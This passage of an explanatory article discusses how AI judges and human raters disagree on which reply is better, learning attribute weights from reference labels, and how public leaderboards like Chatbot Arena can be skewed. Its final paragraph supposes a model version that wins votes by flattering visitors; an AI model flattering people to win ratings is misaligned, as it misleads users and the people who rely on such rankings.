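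Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which was better because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 thought plan B was more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer thought plan A was more insightful.

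The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement because it leaves out two judges that were strongly biased by the order of the replies, as well as every comparison on which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. Agreement was also below that average on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. In some of their disagreements, therefore, at least one judge was wrong about the facts.

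Cao and colleagues measured how much each attribute counted in a judge's overall choices by predicting those choices from a weighted sum of the judge's attribute judgments. Each judge's weights were very stable across two halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91, but different judges' weights correlated at only about 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, weighted empathy more than correctness. This resembles private taste in people, except that a developer chooses which tastes are on the panel. If a developer picked five of the 19 judges at random to vote on the workout plans, the plan that most of the 19 preferred would lose about a third of the time.

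More judges would make the result more stable, but it would still reflect the average priorities of whichever models the developer happened to use, and users have little reason to care about that average.

Cao and colleagues suggest setting the priorities directly. They kept each judge's attribute judgments and learned new weights from reference labels, which came from human or AI preferences or from a benchmark's own criteria. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one benchmark where differences in style made the labels easy to predict, but agreement on the other 16 datasets still rose by an average of 4 percentage points. Learning new weights is probably a better use of a small set of labels than fine-tuning. With 256 labels from each dataset, new weights beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested, although fine-tuning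 did better on three of them with all the training data.

People showed a similar pattern in a test with seven raters, who agreed on which reply was better in 62% of comparisons and on the replies' attributes in 92%. Cao and colleagues tested only 23 cases, mostly chosen from those on which models had disagreed, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that a developer could learn more by asking raters which reply is clearer or more detailed than by hiring more people to say which is better.

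### Votes on a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards pool votes on a much larger scale. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes, so the ranking depends on who visits and what they ask. Suppose 80% of the votes are about everyday questions, where model A beats model B 60% of the time, and 20% are about programming, where A wins only 35%. A then wins 55% of all votes. With 100,000 votes, that figure is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but a programmer who picks the higher-ranked model still gets the one that is worse for programming.

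Guerdan and colleagues point out that such win rates also depend on human ratings, so they have the same problem with ambiguous questions. A visitor who thinks either reply could reasonably win still has to decide how to vote. If most of these visitors vote for the longer reply, the leaderboard will score longer replies as better.

A company that wants a high rank can also optimise for the votes, most simply by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best score. If ten versions are equally good and each has 2,500 votes, the top scorer will appear to win about 51.5% of the time, although its true rate is 50%. With 250,000 votes each, the advantage from luck falls to about 0.15 percentage points. But if one version wins because it flatters visitors, it will keep that advantage however many people vote.
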